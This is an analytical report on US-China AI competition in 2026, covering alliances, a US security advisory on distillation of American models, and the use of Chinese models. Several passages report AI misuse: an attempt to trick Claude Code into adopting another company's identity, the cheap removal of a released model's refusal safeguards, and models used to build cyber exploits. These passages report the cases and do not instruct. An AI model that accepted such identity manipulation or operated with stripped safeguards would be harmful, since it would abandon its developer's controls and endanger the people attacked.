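Japan, South Korea and Australia, all close American allies, had the least to decide. The draft letter would not have required them to leave any organization, though it would have made joining WAICO later harder. Japan's foreign ministry described the AI Opportunity Statement in mild terms, as a shared understanding about promoting innovation and cooperation.

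### Whether pressure would work

Supporters of a firm line point first to China's hold over critical minerals, which it used to retaliate against American tariffs in 2025. Pax Silica is supposed to give its members other suppliers. Mining companies and chip makers are more likely to invest in a partner country they expect to stay reliable in a crisis, and a government that joins rival groups gives them little assurance of this. The Times of Central Asia called Washington's concern understandable for a group that intends to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. It said the important question was what Kazakhstan had promised through WAICO and whether those promises affected any specific Pax Silica project.

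This suggests a narrower rule than the one in the draft. The United States could, for example, bar Huawei equipment from data centres built with American money and leave Kazakhstan free to attend WAICO's meetings. This condition would protect the technology directly, and inspectors could check it.

Critics argue that the demand would drive away the countries Washington most wants to attract. According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, the China analyst Rui Ma wrote that the world was watching one side use supply chains and controlled access as weapons while the other promoted open technology. She added that alliances are not permanent. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant in Washington who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that the pressure could easily backfire, and doubted that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over Beijing on certain issues. Wong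 and colleagues cited the June order on Anthropic's models as a reason for South-East Asian states to refuse, because a country that gave up its Chinese options would be more exposed to the next such order.

Expelling Kazakhstan could also hurt the supply chains that Pax Silica is meant to secure. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) reports this objection from the website Tech Times. The objection is stronger for new projects than for existing trade. Kazakhstan was selling uranium to American reactors before it joined Pax Silica, and would presumably continue if it had to leave. But Pax Silica might help find money and buyers for new ventures, such as a planned Kazakh plant that would produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in chips.

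The draft was also too vague. Tech Times observed that it set no deadline, did not define a conflicting commitment, and gave no procedure for deciding who had broken the rules. Washington's real leverage would be advanced chips, which data centres have to replace every few years. Tech Times gave the example of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. G42 knew what it had to do and what it stood to gain. Kazakhstan, by contrast, would have given up its place in WAICO to keep a non-binding membership whose benefits were mostly still to come.

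Events up to September don't settle the argument. Eight of WAICO's nine new members by mid-August had signed in July, before anyone outside the US government is known to have heard of the letter, so its growth is weak evidence that countries were rejecting American pressure. Kazakhstan kept working with China after the draft leaked, but it might respond differently to a formal demand backed by a threat to its chip supply. Singapore had not yet joined, so its decision on the invitation would be a better test of whether the warning could deter a country from joining.

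## The September security advisory and the use of Chinese models since

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory, a kind of notice they more often use to warn about hackers. It contained the fullest public version of the accusation that the State Department had told its diplomats to raise in April. China dismissed it the next day, ABC News reported.

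### What the agencies alleged

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) called the detail on each company unusually specific. The table summarises that detail.

| Company | Period alleged | American models | Purpose alleged |
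|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from all four families | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Improving M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 versions | Improving Step 4's coding and agent work |
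| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies hid their requests by spreading them across resellers, cloud services and shared subscriptions. MiniMax had also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies' boldest judgment was that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement. Anthropic had said in February only that Chinese progress depended on it "in significant part", and Helen Toner had told senators it was probably not the main reason Chinese companies kept pace. The agencies based their judgment on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the scale they described was no larger than the scale Anthropic reported. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16.55 million exchanges Anthropic counted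 for three companies would come to about 33 billion tokens. The scale and careful organisation of the campaigns show how much the companies wanted the outputs, but do not establish how much the outputs improved their models.

### Problems with the evidence

The dates given for DeepSeek are inconsistent. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 American models listed for it existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The last two also came out after the period the agencies gave, which ended in mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

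The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so Moonshot didn't need false accounts to train on its answers. The list also seems to count one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These smaller oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies listed every American model that turned up in their information without checking whether each use was improper.

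The agencies repeated Michael Kratsios's July claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5. They called the amount of data "significant" but gave no figure.

Some of the advisory's evidence was already public. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies cited MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February, and industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. This part of the advisory therefore does not independently confirm the companies' account. Other details, such as how StepFun shared accounts among its employees or how companies chose the cheapest route to a model, may have come from intelligence, because an American provider would find them hard to learn from its own records.

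Stronger independent support came in November from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It concluded that Chinese entities were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of leading American ones. The documents came from Chinese sources, so they don't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI correctly identifying who was behind an account. They are better evidence that the practice is common in China than that a particular company used false accounts.

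The agencies also said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. At $15 per million output tokens, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet models, even 10 billion tokens of answers would have cost about $150,000, less than 3 percent of DeepSeek's figure. The omission is large only if the true cost includes a share of what the American companies spent developing their models. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

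### What Beijing knew

The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In American intelligence reports, this word usually means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, though a cybersecurity advisory need not follow that scale. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies blamed the companies themselves and offered no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

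The claim that Beijing was aware of the campaigns is modest. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their accusations publicly in February, and Chinese spokespeople had been answering the White House since April. By September Beijing certainly knew of the accusations, even if it knew nothing else about what the accused companies were doing. Ordering or paying for the campaigns would be much more serious.

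Others soon blurred this distinction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it, which is a stronger claim than "aware". In November the chairmen of two House committees wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". A diplomat who repeated that to a foreign ministry would be claiming more than the agencies had.

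### Advice for AI companies

The State Department wrote its cable for foreign officials, while the security agencies addressed their recommendations to American AI companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies asked developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information with one another. None of these measures would help a ministry decide whether to install a Chinese model.

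The advisory nevertheless went further than the cable by linking the accusation to particular models, including K2, K3 and M2, and not just to companies. Governments that wanted to avoid models allegedly built on stolen answers now had a list to start from.

Adding Alibaba made that list much harder to act on. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In March, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reported that other developers had derived over 100,000 models from Qwen. Many have different names, so a customer may not know that a local company's chatbot started as Qwen.

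The advice to alter answers could also make American models less attractive abroad, where customers had already learned in June that Washington could cut off an American model. The agencies recommended that developers not tell suspected distillers they were getting worse answers, because the distillers would then look for a way around the measure. SecureWorld warned that legitimate heavy users might wonder whether their own answers had been downgraded, and that companies would sometimes misjudge who was distilling. A foreign university that sends Claude thousands of similar questions through a reseller could look much like a distiller.

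### No allied signatures

The NSA named only the three American agencies in its announcement, and no allied agency appears to have endorsed or reissued the advisory. The advisory called for sharing information with "allied nations", so the agencies evidently saw a role for other governments. It also appeared in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. But the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) carries a notice that such entries do not represent the views of the organisation or its members.

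Allies have often co-signed American warnings about Chinese hackers. In August 2025 agencies from 12 other countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, joined an American advisory on state-sponsored Chinese groups that had broken into telecommunications networks around the world. A year earlier the United States and six other countries joined a similar Australian-led advisory on the hacking group APT40.

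The two cases differ in ways that could explain the missing signatures. The hackers had broken into networks in many countries, so each agency had victims of its own to protect. In the distillation case, all the named victims were American companies, and the recommendations were addressed to them. Breaking into a telephone network is also a crime almost everywhere, while the legal status of distillation is disputed.

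American agencies do not always seek foreign co-authors for warnings about China. On 26 August the NSA, the FBI and a military cyber unit issued a warning about a Chinese hacking group, and it too named no allied agency (NSA, 2026). Nobody has reported that Washington asked its allies to sign the September advisory, so their absence from it is not evidence that any of them refused.

### Downloads before and after April

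The available figures point to growth in downloads of Chinese models, but they can't show what happened after April, so they don't establish whether the cable put foreign users off.

The best earlier figures come from *Beyond DeepSeek*, an analysis by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In November 2026 the House committees put the Chinese share over the preceding year at 41 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

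If both sources counted downloads in the same way, the Chinese share more than doubled between the two periods. But it is unclear which year the committees meant. Even if that year ended in November 2026, about five of its 12 months came before the cable, and if the committees used an older figure, nearly all 12 may have. Most of the increase could therefore have come before April. Even a rise after April would not prove that the warning had failed, because downloads might have grown faster without it.

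There seem to be no public figures comparing the use of Chinese models in individual countries before and after April. A global total could hide opposite changes, such as a fall in Japan and a rise in India. The best evidence for particular countries is still anecdotal, such as reports that Indian companies were evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen after the June order on Anthropic's models.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. If a software company's automatic tests fetched a small Qwen model 200 times a day, they would add 73,000 downloads a year without any customer seeing an answer. A bank that downloaded a larger model once and used it for every customer enquiry would add only one. Download counts also miss people who use a Chinese model through an app or a cloud service. They mainly show what developers are interested in trying. The number of derived models is better evidence that developers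 are building on a model, but it doesn't show whether anyone relies on the result.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese models lead in downloads, but American companies earn far more directly from the use of their models. This is partly because the best American models are available only for a fee, while a company that downloads Qwen may never pay Alibaba anything. Sales figures therefore understate how widely people use Chinese models.

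### American companies that use Chinese models

On 29 April, five days after the cable, two House committees opened an investigation into the use of Chinese models. Their chairmen were concerned about models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The investigators questioned three American companies and published their report on 20 November.

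Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere's Cursor coding tool uses the Kimi-based Composer 2. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had not paid any Chinese developer.

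The committees did not choose these companies at random and called them "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show how common such use is. Other American executives have been open about using Chinese models. According to a July news story reposted on Slashdot, the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy promoted them as a way to cut costs.

This makes the advice given abroad harder to defend. If an American diplomat had warned a foreign official about Qwen or Kimi, the official could ask why companies in San Francisco were using them. All three companies could easily buy American models and had engineers who could test the alternatives. Their choice suggests that for jobs such as customer support, price and the freedom to adapt the model mattered more than any shortfall in performance.

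The diplomat could fairly reply that the American government does not choose Airbnb's software. Running Qwen on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged. A poor country's ministry might lack the staff to test a model as carefully as Airbnb can. A summary of a complaint about a holiday flat is also much less sensitive than a diplomatic e-mail.

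The harder problem for Washington is the lack of an American open-weight model as good as the best Chinese ones. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen recognised that companies choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. An American diplomat could recommend a closed American model, but a government that wanted to run a model on its own servers would have had to accept a weaker one to avoid using a Chinese model.

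The chairmen compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash's evidence partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Replacing an AI model will often be easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of masts.

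### When the models became stronger

In the April cable, the State Department warned that distilled models performed worse than their test scores suggested. By November, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee were also worried that Chinese models had become too capable. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The model was comparable in ability to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

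Both concerns can be valid, because a model may be weak at one task and dangerously good at another, but they give governments different reasons for caution. A distilled model that performs worse than it seems to puts the people who rely on it at risk, while one that is good at hacking also endangers everyone else, so refusing to use it offers no protection.

South Korea blocked DeepSeek on official devices in early 2025. According to public reports cited by the committees, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which software officials may install could not have prevented these breaches.

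Z.ai's model also bears on the cable's claim that distillation campaigns strip safeguards. By the committees' account, the model as released refused roughly 95 percent of requests. An estimated $4,400 of computing cut that rate to between 3 and 6 percent. So a company that Washington accuses of distillation had published a model with substantial safeguards, which someone else could remove cheaply. American open-weight models carry the same danger, though few are as good at hacking.

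The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. They also wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A bill of materials could also help foreign governments, whatever they think of the accusation, because they could use it to find Qwen inside a product sold under another name.

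### Penalties and outreach since September

The US government had apparently imposed no sanctions for distillation itself by early December. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging it to add the companies to the Entity List. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. If the agencies are right, Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026 despite being listed.

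On 20 October, the government issued an order banning DeepSeek, one of the companies named in the cable, from federal agencies. This gave American diplomats a better answer than they had in April if a foreign official asked what Washington itself was doing. Congress was slower, and the bill for federal guidance on distillation that Johnson reported two days later was only a proposal.

Technical and commercial measures had the clearest effects. In October Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder for customers to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule covers chips, not distillation, but it affects some of the same companies.

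The American companies' safeguards appear to have slowed at least one Chinese laboratory. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power.

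The delay is also some of the best evidence so far that distillation mattered to Z.ai. If blocking access to American models' answers slows a laboratory down, the laboratory was probably getting something valuable from them. But this evidence comes from one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the reason for the delay. On 23 November, Z.ai also released a different model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai could still make progress by improving its own engineering.

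The State Department's role is harder to see because, apart from the August draft letter about WAICO, no later message to foreign governments that might be the cable's promised "follow-up" has become public. The chip rule, by contrast, had visible effects abroad within about a week. Data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reported. The rule directly affected what their owners could sell and to whom, so it did not depend on persuading them that distillation was theft.
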